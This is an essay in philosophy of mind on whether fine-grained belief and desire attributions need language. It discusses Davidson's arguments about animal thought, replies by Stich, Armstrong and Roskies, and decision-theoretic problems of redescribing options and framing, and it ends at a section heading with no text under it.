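# Whether language is needed to attribute fine-grained beliefs and desires

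## Beliefs, desires and the grain of an attribution

Philosophers have argued since at least the seventeenth century about whether animals think, and much of the argument has been about speech. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Animal Minds*, René Descartes held that only declarative speech shows for certain that a creature thinks. Animals never make statements, and he thought the best explanation was that they have no thoughts to state. A century later, David Hume found it obvious that animals think and reason, because they behave so much like people. The best-known twentieth-century opponent of the view that animals think was the American philosopher Donald Davidson (1917–2003), who argued that a creature without language has no beliefs or desires. He also argued, more modestly, that behavior without speech does not show exactly what a creature believes or wants.

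The modest claim, if true, applies to infants and to adults who have no language, as well as to dogs and apes. It also affects machine learning, where engineers build systems that infer what a person wants from what the person does. Language models, the neural networks behind chat systems, present the opposite difficulty because they produce a great deal of text but little other behavior to check it against.

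### Attitudes and their contents

A propositional attitude is a state such as believing, wanting or intending, directed at something that a that-clause can state. What the clause states is the attitude's content. Different attitudes can have the same content. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Donald Davidson*, someone who believes that there is eggplant for dinner holds a certain proposition true, and someone who desires that there be eggplant for dinner wants the same proposition to be true. "Oedipus wants to marry Jocasta" has no that-clause, but it also attributes a propositional attitude, since he wants it to be true that he marries her.

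Philosophers disagree about what propositions are. In *Davidson on Believers* (2015), Adina Roskies mentions sentences, sets of possible worlds and states of affairs as candidates, but declines to choose among them. The question about animals arises on any of these views.

Beliefs and desires explain actions in pairs. A woman flips a switch because she wants the light on and believes that flipping the switch will turn it on. Without both states, the action would not make sense. Davidson added an idea from the philosopher G. E. M. Anscombe, that people act intentionally only "under a description". If a prowler is hiding outside, the woman also alerts him when she flips the switch. Turning on the light and alerting the prowler are the same action described in two ways, but it is intentional only under the first description, because she did not know he was there. Explaining her action therefore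 requires knowing how she thought of it, as well as which event took place.

### Opaque and transparent attribution

In Sophocles's play, Oedipus marries Jocasta, the widowed queen of Thebes, without knowing that she is his mother. "Jocasta" and "Oedipus's mother" are coextensive descriptions, which means that they are different descriptions of the same thing. Swapping one for the other keeps a plain report of the wedding true, since if Oedipus married Jocasta, he married his mother. But the same swap can make a report of what he wants false. Oedipus wants to marry Jocasta but does not want to marry his mother, and he has stayed away from the city where he grew up to avoid doing so. An attribution is opaque if swapping coextensive descriptions can make it false, as it does here.

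The second sentence can also be read another way. A servant who knows the family history might say before the wedding that the poor man wants to marry his mother. The servant is right if he only means to point out which woman Oedipus wants to marry. Read this way, the attribution is transparent, which means that swapping coextensive descriptions cannot make it false. Much of the literature calls opaque attributions *de dicto* and transparent ones *de re*. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, an opaque attribution is used to describe how someone thinks of a thing, while a transparent one is used only to identify the thing that the thought is about. An attribution is fine-grained if it distinguishes beliefs or desires about the same thing under different descriptions.

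Suppose someone watches the courtship from across a courtyard and hears nothing. Oedipus walks toward Jocasta, brings her gifts and stands beside her at the altar. Everything he does toward Jocasta he also does toward his mother, because they are the same woman. The watcher can say with some confidence which woman Oedipus wants to marry, but has seen nothing to distinguish him from a man who knows she is his mother and wants to marry her anyway. Oedipus's answer if someone asked him would distinguish the two, and so would his reaction when he learns the truth, which in the play is to put out his eyes. Blinding himself is not speech, but he does it because of what others tell him. The example therefore leaves open whether circumstances could be arranged cleverly enough to reveal fine-grained differences without any words.

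### Radical interpretation

Davidson typically approached such questions by asking how an interpreter who knew nothing in advance could find out what somebody believes. *The Relevance of Radical Interpretation*, a critical paper on his method, says he "invariably" did this when discussing the nature of belief.

Radical interpretation is working out a stranger's meanings, beliefs and desires together from observable evidence alone, without a dictionary, a bilingual friend or prior knowledge of the stranger's opinions. Davidson took the setting from his teacher W. V. O. Quine, who had imagined a linguist translating an unknown language from scratch. Davidson's interpreter has slightly more to go on than Quine's linguist, because the interpreter can tell that a speaker holds a sentence true without knowing what it means, much as one can tell that a foreigner is asserting something.

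Whether the stranger holds a sentence true depends on both what it means and what she believes, and the interpreter starts without knowing either. Suppose a rabbit runs across a field and she utters a sentence that she evidently holds true. The sentence might mean that there is a rabbit, and she believes that there is one. Or it might mean that there is a cat, and she has misjudged what she saw. The interpreter could work out her meaning if he knew her belief, or her belief if he knew her meaning.

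Davidson's way out, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets it out, goes roughly as follows.

1. The interpreter notes the circumstances in which the speaker holds each sentence true.
2. He assumes that on simple and visible matters she is mostly right. This lets him use his own view of the field as a guide to hers, and so give the sentence a provisional meaning.
3. He tests that meaning against her other utterances and against what she does. Where it fits badly he changes either the meaning or the belief that he has attributed to her.
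4. He goes on adjusting one against the other until the two together make sense of her behavior as a whole.

The assumption in the second step belongs to what Davidson called the principle of charity. The interpreter assumes coherence, meaning that the speaker's beliefs fit together well enough to count as rational, and correspondence, meaning that her most basic beliefs are about the things in the world that cause them and are largely true. Davidson thought that interpretation was impossible without this principle. If the interpreter didn't assume correspondence, he could take the rabbit sentence to mean anything, as long as he attributed a strange enough mistake to the speaker. And without coherence, nothing she says now would limit what she might mean a minute later. People do believe false and even absurd things, and the interpreter may withdraw any single attribution. But on Davidson's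 view he cannot give up the assumption altogether, because he would then have no basis for interpreting her.

Even a perfect interpreter will not arrive at a single theory of what a speaker means and believes, because several theories can fit all the evidence equally well while differing in particular meanings and beliefs. Davidson called this the indeterminacy of interpretation, but he did not think it made meanings and beliefs unreal. He compared rival interpretations to the Celsius and Fahrenheit scales, which assign different numbers to the same temperature but preserve the same overall pattern.

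### Interpretationism

Davidson also holds that there is nothing more to having beliefs than what such an interpreter could find. This view, interpretationism, says that to have beliefs and desires is to be interpretable as having them by someone who assumes the creature is rational. Roskies points out that it answers three questions at once: what makes it the case that a creature has attitudes, which attitudes it has, and when anyone is justified in attributing them. She borrows the philosopher Alex Byrne's formula that there is "no gap" between our best judgments about what someone believes and what they actually believe.

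Interpretationists hold that a creature lacks a belief if an interpreter who knew all its actual and possible behavior would still have no grounds for attributing that belief. Beliefs differ in this way from tumors, which a patient can have even when no available test detects them. This is why Davidson closely tied the question of what a dog thinks to the question of what evidence could show it. He denied that this made him a behaviorist. In his view, attitudes do not reduce to behavior, and nobody can specify in advance which behavior proves which belief.

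Roskies has several objections to how Davidson used this view. She argues first that interpretationism by itself gives no reason to favor speech over other behavior. Much of what animals do can be explained by beliefs and desires, and some animals forage about as efficiently as decision theory recommends. Davidson would not have denied that a person who happened to keep silent had beliefs, so he needs a separate argument for treating speech as special. Roskies also objects that even if speech is the best evidence of belief, it need not be the only evidence. A rash, for example, is a reason to suspect Lyme disease, although some people with the disease have no rash and most rashes have other causes. Both points seem right, because interpretationism ties the facts about belief to the evidence without specifying what counts as evidence.

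Her remaining complaint is that Davidson merges the question of what makes it possible for a creature to have beliefs with the question of how we could tell that it has them. He regarded beliefs as real states with physical causes and effects, and someone who thinks that should ask the first question before the second. This objection is less damaging than it looks, since an interpretationist will answer that the theory merges the two questions deliberately. But it does show that any argument from what we cannot find out about animals to what they lack depends heavily on interpretationism.

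### Three claims about creatures without speech

At least three different claims are in play when philosophers say that fine-grained attitudes need language.

- (a) Without speech we cannot tell which fine-grained attitude a creature has.
- (b) Without speech no fact settles which fine-grained attitude it has.
- (c) Without speech it has no beliefs or desires at all.

Claim (a) is about evidence. If it is true, a dog may still think of its owner in one definite way, though we will never learn which. If (b) is true, the dog has no such definite way of thinking of its owner. Claim (c) is stronger still, since a creature could want a particular thing even if there were no fine-grained fact about how it thinks of that thing.

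Each step down the list needs a further premise. Interpretationism supports the step from (a) to (b), provided that (a) is true of all possible evidence and not just the evidence gathered so far. The step from (b) to (c) requires that every belief or desire have a definite fine-grained content, so that a creature with no fine-grained attitudes has none of any kind. Davidson's own remarks about thermometers give one reason to doubt that premise. He accepted that several interpretations of a speaker can be equally good, but he did not conclude that the speaker believes nothing. The same could be said of the dog. His defenders can reply that rival interpretations of a speaker all preserve a rich pattern of distinctions, whereas a dog's behavior is too simple to contain such a pattern. It will take experiments to find out how much pattern animal behavior contains.

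Davidson moved among the three claims. "Thought and Talk" (1975) opens with a point few would dispute, that speaking depends on thinking, because to speak is to express thoughts. Its controversial claim is that thinking also depends on speech. In one passage he says that without speech "the evidence will not be adequate to justify the fine distinctions" people normally draw between thoughts, which is claim (a). In another he says that only a creature who interprets the speech of others can have thoughts, which is a version of (c). In "Rational Animals" (1982) he discusses the philosopher Norman Malcolm's story of a dog that has chased a cat and barks up the wrong tree. He finds it hard even to make sense of questions about how the dog thinks of the tree, which sounds like (b). A few pages later he concedes that his considerations so far suggest only that there cannot be *much* thought without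 language. He then defends (c) with a separate argument that relies on triangulation, in which two creatures react to the same object and to each other's reactions.

John Searle and Colin McGinn took Davidson's argument about fine distinctions to depend on the principle that a creature has no thoughts if we cannot verify what its thoughts are. They objected that being unable to prove what an animal thinks does not prove that it doesn't think. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that Davidson disowned the principle and used this argument only to weaken our confidence in opaque attributions to animals. The reply is fair to that one argument, but Davidson plainly asserted (c) as well as (a). His case for (c) therefore has to rest on his other arguments, and refuting those would not refute (a).

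The practical success of attributing beliefs to animals does not answer (c) either. Davidson granted that we explain and sometimes predict what dogs and frogs do by attributing beliefs and desires to them, and that we have no better general method. He compared this to an onlooker who knows nothing about heat-seeking missiles and explains the path of one by saying that it wants to destroy an airplane. The onlooker may be justified, given what he knows, but he is still wrong. Davidson admitted that the case for animals is stronger than the case for missiles, because the range of their behavior is far closer to ours and we often have no better explanation of it than one that mentions beliefs.

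### Lingualism, mentalism and the position in between

Hans-Johann Glock, in *Animals, thoughts and concepts* (2000), sorts views on animal thought into three groups. Lingualism holds that only creatures with a public language have beliefs and desires. In Davidson's version, a creature must have a language to think anything, but it need not have a separate sentence for every thought, and he saw no reason to hold that people cannot think what they cannot say. Mentalism holds that animals' thoughts differ from ours only in degree, and that the difference arises because animals perceive the world differently. The intermediate position holds that animals can have only simple thoughts. Glock finds this position in common sense and in Wittgenstein, and defends it himself.

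These positions do not correspond one to one with claims (a) to (c). A mentalist can consistently accept (a) by saying that animals have definite thoughts which we are badly placed to identify. Someone with an intermediate view can accept (a) and (b) for most of the distinctions that human languages draw and still reject (c), which only the lingualist needs.

Glock is unconvinced by Davidson's preferred argument, that belief requires the concept of belief. He thinks better of Davidson's arguments from opacity, from the role of concepts in thought, and from the way beliefs depend on one another, because they help show how far thought does require language. But he thinks none of them rules out simple thoughts in animals. He adds that even a modest attribution to an animal fits slightly awkwardly, because "believes" and "wants" belong to a rich vocabulary that people developed to describe one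 another, and these words have connections that go beyond anything in the animal's behavior.

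## Whether a dog's behavior shows how it thinks of a thing

Norman Malcolm came up with the story of the dog and the wrong tree to show that dogs think. A dog chases the neighbor's cat toward an oak. At the last moment the cat swerves and disappears up a nearby maple, but the dog does not see this. It runs to the oak, rears up, paws at the trunk and barks into the branches. People watching from a window say that the dog thinks the cat went up that oak tree.

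Malcolm held that the people at the window would almost surely be right and had exactly the sort of evidence such a statement requires. In his terms, the dog believes that the cat went up the oak, but it does not have the thought that the cat went up the oak. Having the thought would mean being aware of its own awareness, and he agreed that this takes language.

Davidson responds in "Rational Animals" (reprinted in *Subjective, Intersubjective, Objective*, 2001) by adding that the oak is the oldest tree in view. He asks whether the dog then believes that the cat climbed the oldest tree in sight, or that the cat chose the same tree as last time. He finds it hard to make sense of these questions, and infers that nobody can distinguish between the quite different things the dog might believe. The doubt also applies to the dog's desires, because the people at the window explain the barking partly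 by supposing that the dog wants to catch the cat.

Davidson had made the same point in "Thought and Talk", which appeared in Portuguese as *Pensamento e fala* (2013). We say that a dog knows its master is home. Davidson supposes that the master is Mr. Smith, the president of the bank, and asks whether the dog also knows that the president of the bank is home. He uses the example to show that we have no idea how to distinguish a dog's beliefs as finely as we distinguish one another's intentions. In another of the essay's examples, someone can intend to bite into the apple in his hand without intending to bite into the only apple with a worm in it, although they are the same apple.

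### The argument from substitution

The argument behind these examples has five steps.

1. Reports of beliefs and desires are opaque, so swapping coextensive descriptions can make them false.
2. The belief that the cat went up that oak is therefore a different belief from the belief that it went up the oldest tree in sight, even though the oak is the oldest tree in sight.
3. Anyone who attributes one of these beliefs to a creature and withholds the other needs evidence that favors the one over the other.
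4. A creature without speech gives no such evidence. Whatever the dog does to the oak, it also does to the oldest tree in sight.
5. So without speech, the evidence leaves open how the creature thinks of the thing.

Couto (2022) imagines a dog, Fido, whose owner is the President of the United States. When Fido wags his tail at the door, one could say he believes that his owner is home, that the President is in the White House, or that the tallest man in the neighborhood is in the President's official residence. Combining five descriptions of the man with five of the house gives twenty-five reports, all of which fit Fido's behavior.

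The argument depends mostly on step 4, whose two sentences are not equivalent. On the afternoon of the chase, the oak is the oldest tree in sight, so everything the dog does to the oak it also does to the oldest tree in sight. But the two descriptions might not fit its behavior equally well in places where the oak is not the oldest tree. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, several philosophers, including José Bermúdez, reply to Davidson that scientists can vary the conditions and see what the animal discriminates. If such experiments can reveal anything about how an animal thinks of a thing, step 4 is too strong as it stands.

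### What the argument supports

Applied to a single chase, the argument establishes claim (a), that we cannot tell which fine-grained belief the dog has. To establish claim (b), that no fact determines which one it has, the argument also needs interpretationism, and step 4 must hold for everything the dog might do.

Claim (b) also seems to lead directly to (c), the claim that the dog has no beliefs at all. Davidson treats opacity as a mark by which we recognize talk about attitudes. He says that if we keep using "believes" of a dog but allow every swap of terms for the same thing, it is open to question whether we are still attributing an attitude to it. Suppose (b) is true, and no fact favors "that oak" over "the oldest tree in sight". Then swapping one for the other cannot make a true report false, so the report is not opaque, and perhaps it does not attribute a belief.

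The shortcut fails because opacity is a feature of sentences, and people often report real attitudes in sentences that aren't opaque. A servant who says that poor Oedipus wants to marry his mother reports a real desire, and the report stays true if "Jocasta" replaces "his mother". Davidson offered the opacity test only as one way to tell that a sentence attributes an attitude.

Davidson did not think that the substitution argument proved (c). In "Thought and Talk" he says that these considerations will probably persuade dog lovers less than other people, and that they are not an argument. At best, he says, they show that the data will equally justify many different explanations of what a speechless creature does. In "Rational Animals" he calls the case of the oak "preliminary". In 2001 he wrote that even his full set of reasons for tying thought to language was nothing like a proof, and depended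 in part on what he thought we know about creatures like us.

Couto concludes from such passages that Davidson was only ever a skeptic, who held that we can never confirm that speechless creatures think. This is right about the substitution argument, but it fits less well with a footnote to "Rational Animals", where Davidson says he had given at least ten talks entitled "Why Animals Can't Think". He admits that the title was tendentious, but says he had argued in the talks that only creatures with a language can think. This is (c), which he defended on other grounds.

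### A belief about that tree

The people at the window may mean only that the oak is the tree the dog thinks the cat went up, however the dog thinks of it. On this transparent reading, Davidson's question about the oldest tree is easy to answer. The oak is the oldest tree in sight, so the oldest tree in sight is also the tree the dog thinks the cat went up.

Davidson anticipated this reply. He says that a transparent report spares the speaker from finding a description the believer would accept, but still implies that there is one. The believer must be able to pick out the object somehow. Davidson then asks which description would suit the dog. In his view, it could hardly think of the oak as a tree unless it had many general beliefs about trees, such as that they grow and need water.

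This answer has a gap, because being able to pick a thing out somehow is a weaker condition than having a description of it. The dog picks out the oak well enough to run to it, stay at it and ignore the maple. Davidson calls it "misleading" to say that a believer must think of an object under a description, but he relies on that way of speaking in the next sentence. If the dog's ability to pick out the oak by perception is enough, the transparent report can be true and (c) is false. If picking something out has to involve general concepts such as *tree*, the substitution argument is not enough, and Davidson needs his further argument that each belief depends on a network of others.

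The transparent reply does not affect (a), since someone who gives it is no longer trying to say how the dog thinks of the tree. It also applies to only part of the belief report. We can treat "that oak" and "the cat" as merely referring to things, but "went up" still describes what the dog thinks, so we still have to ask whether the dog thinks of the cat as having climbed or as having vanished upward.

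### What a dog cannot think about

A more direct reply to Davidson's bank example is that dogs know nothing about banks, so a dog that hears the key in the door does not believe that the president of the bank is home. We can therefore rule out at least one description even though the dog cannot speak. If the dog does believe that its master is home, replacing "its master" with "the president of the bank" turns a true report into a false one, and reports about dogs' beliefs would pass the opacity test.

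This response needs a true report to start from, and Stephen Stich (1979), in *Do Animals Have Beliefs?*, gives a reason to doubt that there is one. He describes a dog that watches its master bury a meaty bone in the back yard and then paws at the spot. We would naturally say that the dog believes there is a bone in the yard, even though it has no beliefs about where bones come from or what they do in a body. It would take no interest in the bones of the middle ear or the collar bone of a blue whale. It could not tell a real bone from a plastic one coated in flavored soy protein, and nobody could explain the difference to it. Stich adds that we would refuse to attribute beliefs about bones to a human being who was as "irremediably ignorant" of them. The same problem arises for *meat*, *yard* and *burying*, so the reasoning that excluded the bank also excludes every English description of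 what the dog believes.

Stich's argument depends largely on the word "irremediably." A three-year-old knows nothing about the middle ear either, and we say without hesitation that she wants the dog to have its bone. Stich can answer that she, unlike the dog, will eventually learn. But it is odd that her later knowledge should decide what she believes at three. Our ordinary standard for having a concept seems looser than his.

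With a looser standard, the bank response helps somewhat, because it rules out descriptions that connect with nothing in a dog's life, which happen to be the ones Davidson liked to use. It probably rules out "the oldest tree in sight" but not "the same tree as last time", since a dog can remember a tree, and Davidson was too quick to find both of his questions equally hard to understand. The response still leaves several descriptions, though. The dog might think of its master as the one who feeds it, as the one with that smell, or as the one who comes in when the key turns. A dog could think in any of these ways, and on an ordinary evening all three descriptions pick out Mr. Smith. The substitution argument is much stronger with these descriptions than with ones about bank presidents.

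### Armstrong's proposal

The Australian philosopher David Armstrong accepted that dogs lack our concepts, and proposed that they have their own. His book *Belief, Truth and Knowledge* came out in 1973, two years before "Thought and Talk", so it was not written as a reply to Davidson, but it works as one. Stich quotes the central passage. When we say that a dog believes its master is at the door, Armstrong holds, we attribute to it a belief of the form R(a,b), where

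- a is the dog's own concept of the man we call its master,
- b is the dog's own concept of the thing we call the door, and
- R is a concept of the dog's that applies to the same pairs of things, or much the same pairs, as our word "at".

We know which things these concepts apply to, but not how the dog thinks of them. Armstrong calls this a glancing way of talking about a belief. He thinks the dog's belief has an exact content, but that animal psychologists might take generations to find it. He therefore accepts (a), at least for now, and rejects (b) and (c). His proposal also covers the verb, which the simple transparent reply left inside the report, because R replaces "went up" just as b replaces "that oak".

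Stich raises two objections. The smaller one is that ordinary English lets us swap names and descriptions in a transparent report, but not predicates. Suppose Jones believes that the department chairman is going to audit his class, and the people who are going to audit it happen to be exactly the people who have seen a giant panda born in captivity. On any reading of that report, we still cannot conclude that Jones believes the chairman has seen a panda born in captivity. Stich concedes that Armstrong could invent a verb, "believes*", that works as he needs. A dog believes* that its master is at the door if some opaque report of its beliefs is true, the terms in that report refer to the same man and the same door as ours, and its relational term applies to nearly the same pairs of things as "is at". If its master is the president of the bank, the dog also believes* that the president of the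 bank is at the door. This is harmless, because "believes*" makes no claim about how the dog thinks of him.

The larger objection is to the opaque report that "believes*" takes for granted. Suppose psychologists have a full list of the shapes, textures and organic molecules that set off a dog's bone-recognizing behavior, so that the dog responds to an object if and only if it has the listed properties. When such an object is in front of it, the dog does not believe that there is a bone there, for the reasons already given. It certainly does not believe that there is an object there with those geometric and chemical properties, since that would require it to know geometry and chemistry. So even knowing exactly what the dog's concept applies to does not bring us closer to a sentence that states its belief.

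This is a good argument against Armstrong's optimism about psychologists. It is less damaging to the claim that the dog's belief has a definite content, because a content might be definite even if no one can put it into English. Davidson himself says in "Thought and Talk" that he does not assume we can put every thought a creature has into a that-clause. Stich goes further and argues that belief cannot require a content that we can state. Otherwise a scientist of the far future, explaining to students a theory unlike anything we know, would be expressing no beliefs. The comparison is imperfect, since the scientist's students could state what the scientist believes and no one can do this for the dog. But it does show that our failure to state the content of the dog's belief proves little about whether that content is definite.

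Stich himself concludes that the question whether animals have beliefs has no answer. Their inner states may interact with desires and perception just as beliefs do, but these states lack a content we can specify, and the ordinary concept of belief does not settle whether they still count as beliefs. He also worries that a belief without a specifiable content could not be true or false. Armstrong's scheme seems to avoid this difficulty. If a, b and R apply to the things Armstrong says they do, then the belief is true when the master is at the door and false when he isn't, however the dog thinks of him. We can likewise say that Malcolm's dog was wrong about where the cat was without knowing how the dog thinks of oaks.

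Armstrong gives no evidence that his letters stand for something definite. He writes as though the dog had one particular concept of its master, which we have yet to discover. If several candidates fitted everything the dog would ever do, an interpretationist would say there was nothing left to discover. So his proposal blocks the inference from (a) to (c), but it blocks the inference to (b) only for people who already reject interpretationism, or who expect the dog's behavior to favor one candidate in the end.

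### Whether only speech draws fine distinctions

Roskies thinks the argument is invalid. As she reconstructs it, Davidson reasons that propositional attitudes have a certain property, such as opacity or a definite content, that language has this property too, and that attitudes therefore require language. The conclusion would follow only if nothing except language had the property, and she finds no argument for that. She also doubts that all our own beliefs have definite contents. She adds that even if thinking did require something like a language, it might be the inner code that Jerry Fodor called the language of thought, which a creature could have without being able to speak or understand a word.

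This objection is decisive against an argument for (c), but Davidson's argument for (a) has a different form. He starts from the fine distinctions between beliefs and asks what evidence could justify drawing them. He does not infer that thought needs language from a resemblance between the two. Step 4 of his argument contains the "only" that Roskies says is missing, so her complaint is better put as a demand that he defend that step. He hardly defends it in these passages, where he asks how we would decide what the dog thinks and says he has no idea.

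Fodor's inner code bears on (b). If the dog's brain contains one symbol for the man who feeds it and another for the man with that smell, then the symbol active when the key turns could settle how the dog is thinking of Mr. Smith, even if its behavior never showed this. Davidson would not have accepted such evidence, because he found it implausible that strict laws connect thoughts with states of the nervous system. But that is a separate and contested thesis, and a reader who does not share it has no reason to treat behavior as decisive.

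The best support for step 4 may be Davidson's remark in "Thought and Talk" that, without speech, it is much harder still to distinguish a general thought from a series of particular ones, or to attribute a conditional thought or a hope that everyone is loved by someone. Suppose a dog has checked three bowls and walks away. It may believe that all the bowls are empty, or that this one is empty, and that one, and that one. The transparent reply does not help here, because the two beliefs differ in structure, and pointing at the bowls cannot show which structure the dog's belief has.

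## Why choices do not show what the options are to the chooser

Decision theory is the mathematical study of how beliefs and desires combine in choices. Davidson, who ran experiments on it at Stanford in the 1950s, came to think that it could not by itself let a researcher work backward from choices to the beliefs and desires behind them. If it could, a researcher could learn what an animal believes and wants from its choices, without asking it anything.

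### Working backward from a choice

People rarely know for certain how their actions will turn out, so decision theorists treat most actions as gambles. They give each possible outcome a utility, which is a number for how much the agent values it. They also give the agent a degree of belief, between 0 and 1, that the outcome will follow if she acts. The expected utility of an action A is then

EU(A) = p₁u₁ + p₂u₂ + … + pₙuₙ

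where u₁ to uₙ are the utilities of the possible outcomes and p₁ to pₙ are the agent's degrees of belief in them, given that she does A. A rational agent chooses the action with the highest expected utility.

An observer sees only the choice and has to infer both the chooser's degrees of belief and her utilities. Suppose a woman takes an umbrella to work. Carrying it lowers her utility by one unit, so taking it makes sense if her degree of belief in rain, multiplied by how much she minds getting wet, is more than one. Her choice is consistent with thinking rain is as likely as not and moderately minding getting wet (0.5 × 3 = 1.5), but also with thinking rain is very unlikely and hating getting wet (0.05 × 30 = 1.5). The interpreter of the rabbit sentence had a similar problem, having to work out both a meaning and a belief from one piece of evidence. Frank Ramsey solved the decision theorist's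 version in the 1920s by first finding a proposition that the agent thinks exactly as likely as its negation.

Any such method works only if the agent's preferences are consistent. For example, they must be transitive, which means that if she prefers A to B and B to C, she also prefers A to C. When her preferences meet this and a few other requirements, she chooses as if she were maximizing expected utility, and the observer can assign the numbers.

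### Who decides what the options are

In "A Unified Theory of Thought, Meaning, and Action" (1980), Davidson objects that nobody can apply this theory without already knowing which propositions the agent is choosing between. He adds that we generally find out exactly what someone wants or believes "only by interpreting his speech."

Suppose a researcher offers a dog a bowl of beef on the left and a bowl of biscuits on the right. The dog goes left, and the researcher records that it prefers beef to biscuits. But the dog may have chosen the left side, the warmer food or the bowl its owner touched last. The researcher can rule out some other explanations by swapping the bowls, warming the biscuits and wearing gloves. Still, someone has to list the options before the calculation can begin, and the formula provides no way to check that the list matches the dog's.

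Davidson thought the difficulty was most obvious with the complex bets that decision theorists use, such as a bet that wins a horse if a coin lands heads. He somewhat overstated this, since a monkey can learn from experience that a lever delivers a reward half the time. But the researcher still has to decide how to describe what the monkey has learned.

The difficulty also arises with human subjects. An experimenter usually describes the options to them, so in effect they choose between sentences, and the experimenter assumes he knows what those sentences mean to them. Davidson says experimental results have repeatedly challenged this assumption. But the experimenter can check it against the many other things people say.

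### Maurice's circle

The philosopher John Broome invented Maurice, a character whose choices make no sense until someone redescribes his options. As *Rational Preferences and Reindividuation of Relevant Alternatives in Decision Theory* (Mamou, 2018) describes him, Maurice prefers staying home to going to Rome, going to Rome to going mountaineering, and going mountaineering to staying home. No set of utilities fits these preferences, because home would need a higher utility than Rome, Rome a higher one than mountaineering, and mountaineering a higher one than home.

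Maurice has an answer. If he stays home when he could have gone mountaineering, he will look like a coward, but nobody will think him a coward for turning down Rome. He therefore sees two different options where the observer wrote "staying home", and he ranks four options in all:

1. staying home when the alternative is Rome
2. going to Rome
3. going mountaineering
4. staying home when the alternative is mountaineering

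The circle is gone. Utilities of 4, 3, 2 and 1 fit the ranking, and Maurice has not changed a single choice.

Sometimes a redescription like this is plainly right. In an example Mamou takes from the economist Amartya Sen, a friend offers a guest two desserts and will eat whichever one the guest leaves. The guest takes a big apple over an orange and an orange over a small apple, but takes the small apple over the big one. These choices make sense because taking the big apple is rude only when the other dessert is a small apple.

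But the same maneuver can make any set of choices consistent. Suppose someone chooses haphazardly between pairs of things, and we describe each thing as "this, when the alternative is that". Three things make three pairs, so there are six options, each of which appears in exactly one choice. Transitivity restricts a person's choices only if the same option appears in more than one of them, and here none does. We can make the choices consistent by giving every chosen option a utility of 1 and every rejected option a utility of 0. If the person chooses differently when offered the same pair again, we can add the date to the description.

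Broome calls this the emptiness problem. He used it against the followers of Hume described in *Can a Humean be moderate?* (1993), who hold that no preference is irrational on its own but some combinations are. Unless they limit how options can be split, they can never call a combination irrational. Broome suggests two possible limits. One counts options as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. The other allows the split but requires Maurice to be indifferent between the two ways of staying home unless he has a rational ground for preferring one. Either limit implies that some single preferences are irrational, which these Humeans deny.

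James Dreier tried to find a limit in Maurice's own preferences. His test, as Mamou reports it, is whether Maurice would prefer staying home, when the alternative is Rome, over going mountaineering. If he would, then he cares what he is turning down when he stays home. But nobody can offer him this choice, because once mountaineering is on offer, staying home means turning down mountaineering. Nothing Maurice chooses could therefore reveal the preference, and Dreier suggests asking him.

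Mamou objects to the test with a second character, Mauricette, who makes the same three choices as Maurice but for different reasons. She loves skiing and loves cities even more, but she gets homesick in Rome if she could have stayed home. She prefers mountaineering to staying home whether or not she could have gone to Rome, so she fails Dreier's test, although her preferences seem as reasonable as Maurice's. Dreier could extend the test to every comparison of this kind, but Mamou thinks this would demand too much of people, who would have to rank many options they could never choose between.

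The extended test does not seem unreasonable to common sense, but Mauricette matters here because she and Maurice make exactly the same choices from different lists of options. His list has two ways of staying home and one way of going to Rome, and on hers the numbers are reversed.

More choices would help to tell them apart. Suppose Maurice stays home when nobody will ever know that he turned down mountaineering. An observer would naturally conclude that he had been worried about his reputation, but this assumes that Maurice cares about his reputation and does not care, for example, that the second choice fell on a Tuesday. The assumption is sensible, and Davidson's principle of charity allows assumptions of this kind, but it comes from the observer's knowledge of what people tend to care about, not from the choices. Mamou reaches a similar conclusion about decision theory in general. Its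 users take for granted that their description of a problem includes everything relevant to the agent, and he thinks a separate theory is needed to determine when it does. For a dog, we would have to build that theory while knowing much less about what might be relevant.

### The same outcome in different words

A change of wording can change what people choose, even when the facts stay the same. The best-known demonstration is Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman's *The framing of decisions and the psychology of choice* (1981). In short questionnaires, they asked students at Stanford and the University of British Columbia to imagine that a disease is expected to kill 600 people.

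One group of 152 students chose between a program that would save 200 of 600 people and a program with a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. The sure program was chosen by 72 percent. Another group of 155 read the same story but chose between a program under which 400 people would die and a program with a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that all 600 would. Only 22 percent of this group chose the sure program. Both groups had the same options, since 200 people live and 400 die under either sure program, and the two gambles have the same odds and outcomes.

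Tversky and Kahneman explain the choices by proposing that people judge outcomes as gains or losses from some starting point. The word "saved" suggests starting from 600 deaths, so 200 survivors are a gain worth securing. The word "die" suggests starting from everyone alive, so 400 deaths are a loss worth gambling to avoid. Losses also weigh more heavily than gains of the same size. FORRT's *Framing Effect*, a textbook chapter on these experiments, gives the example that losing €20 feels worse than finding €20 feels good.

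In 2014 the Many Labs project, led by Richard Klein, repeated the disease problem with more than 6,000 participants in 36 samples. The shift appeared again at roughly half its original size, so the effect is probably smaller than it first looked.

Researchers disagree about what the students took the sentences to mean, and this bears directly on Davidson's point about experiments. "200 people will be saved" might mean that at least 200 will be saved, and "400 people will die" might mean that at least 400 will die. On these readings the two sure programs are different, and the students had a good reason to treat them differently. David Mandel reported in 2014 that the shift disappeared when he added the word "exactly". Other researchers have found that the shift persists after this sort of clarification, so misreading probably does not explain all of it.

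If it doesn't, then at least some people's preferences depend on how they think of an outcome as well as on what it is. Tversky and Kahneman compared different groups of students, so their percentages do not show that any one student would have switched. But a researcher who recorded only how many people would live or die could not explain why the two groups chose so differently.

The usual view is that anyone who switches in this way has made a mistake, but José Luis Bermúdez argues in *Against extensionality* (2022) that this is true of only some framing effects. Extensionality is the principle that a rational person's preferences do not change when only the description of the options changes. His leading counterexample is Agamemnon, the Greek king whose fleet cannot sail for Troy until he sacrifices his daughter Iphigenia to Artemis. Agamemnon would rather obey Artemis than fail his ships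 and people, but he would rather fail them than murder his daughter. Unlike Oedipus, he knows that "obeying Artemis" and "murdering his daughter" describe the same act. Bermúdez thinks he can still be rational, because each description brings out a real reason for or against the act.

Dohrn, in *Can quasi-cyclical preferences be rational?*, questions whether anyone has preferences of this kind and whether they could be rational. One could say instead that Agamemnon has conflicting reasons and no settled preference until he makes up his mind. This seems at least as natural as Bermúdez's account, and Agamemnon's choice is consistent with both. Someone who watches him kill Iphigenia learns that he chose this over giving up the war, but not whether he was thinking of it as obedience or as murder.

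### Davidson's remedy

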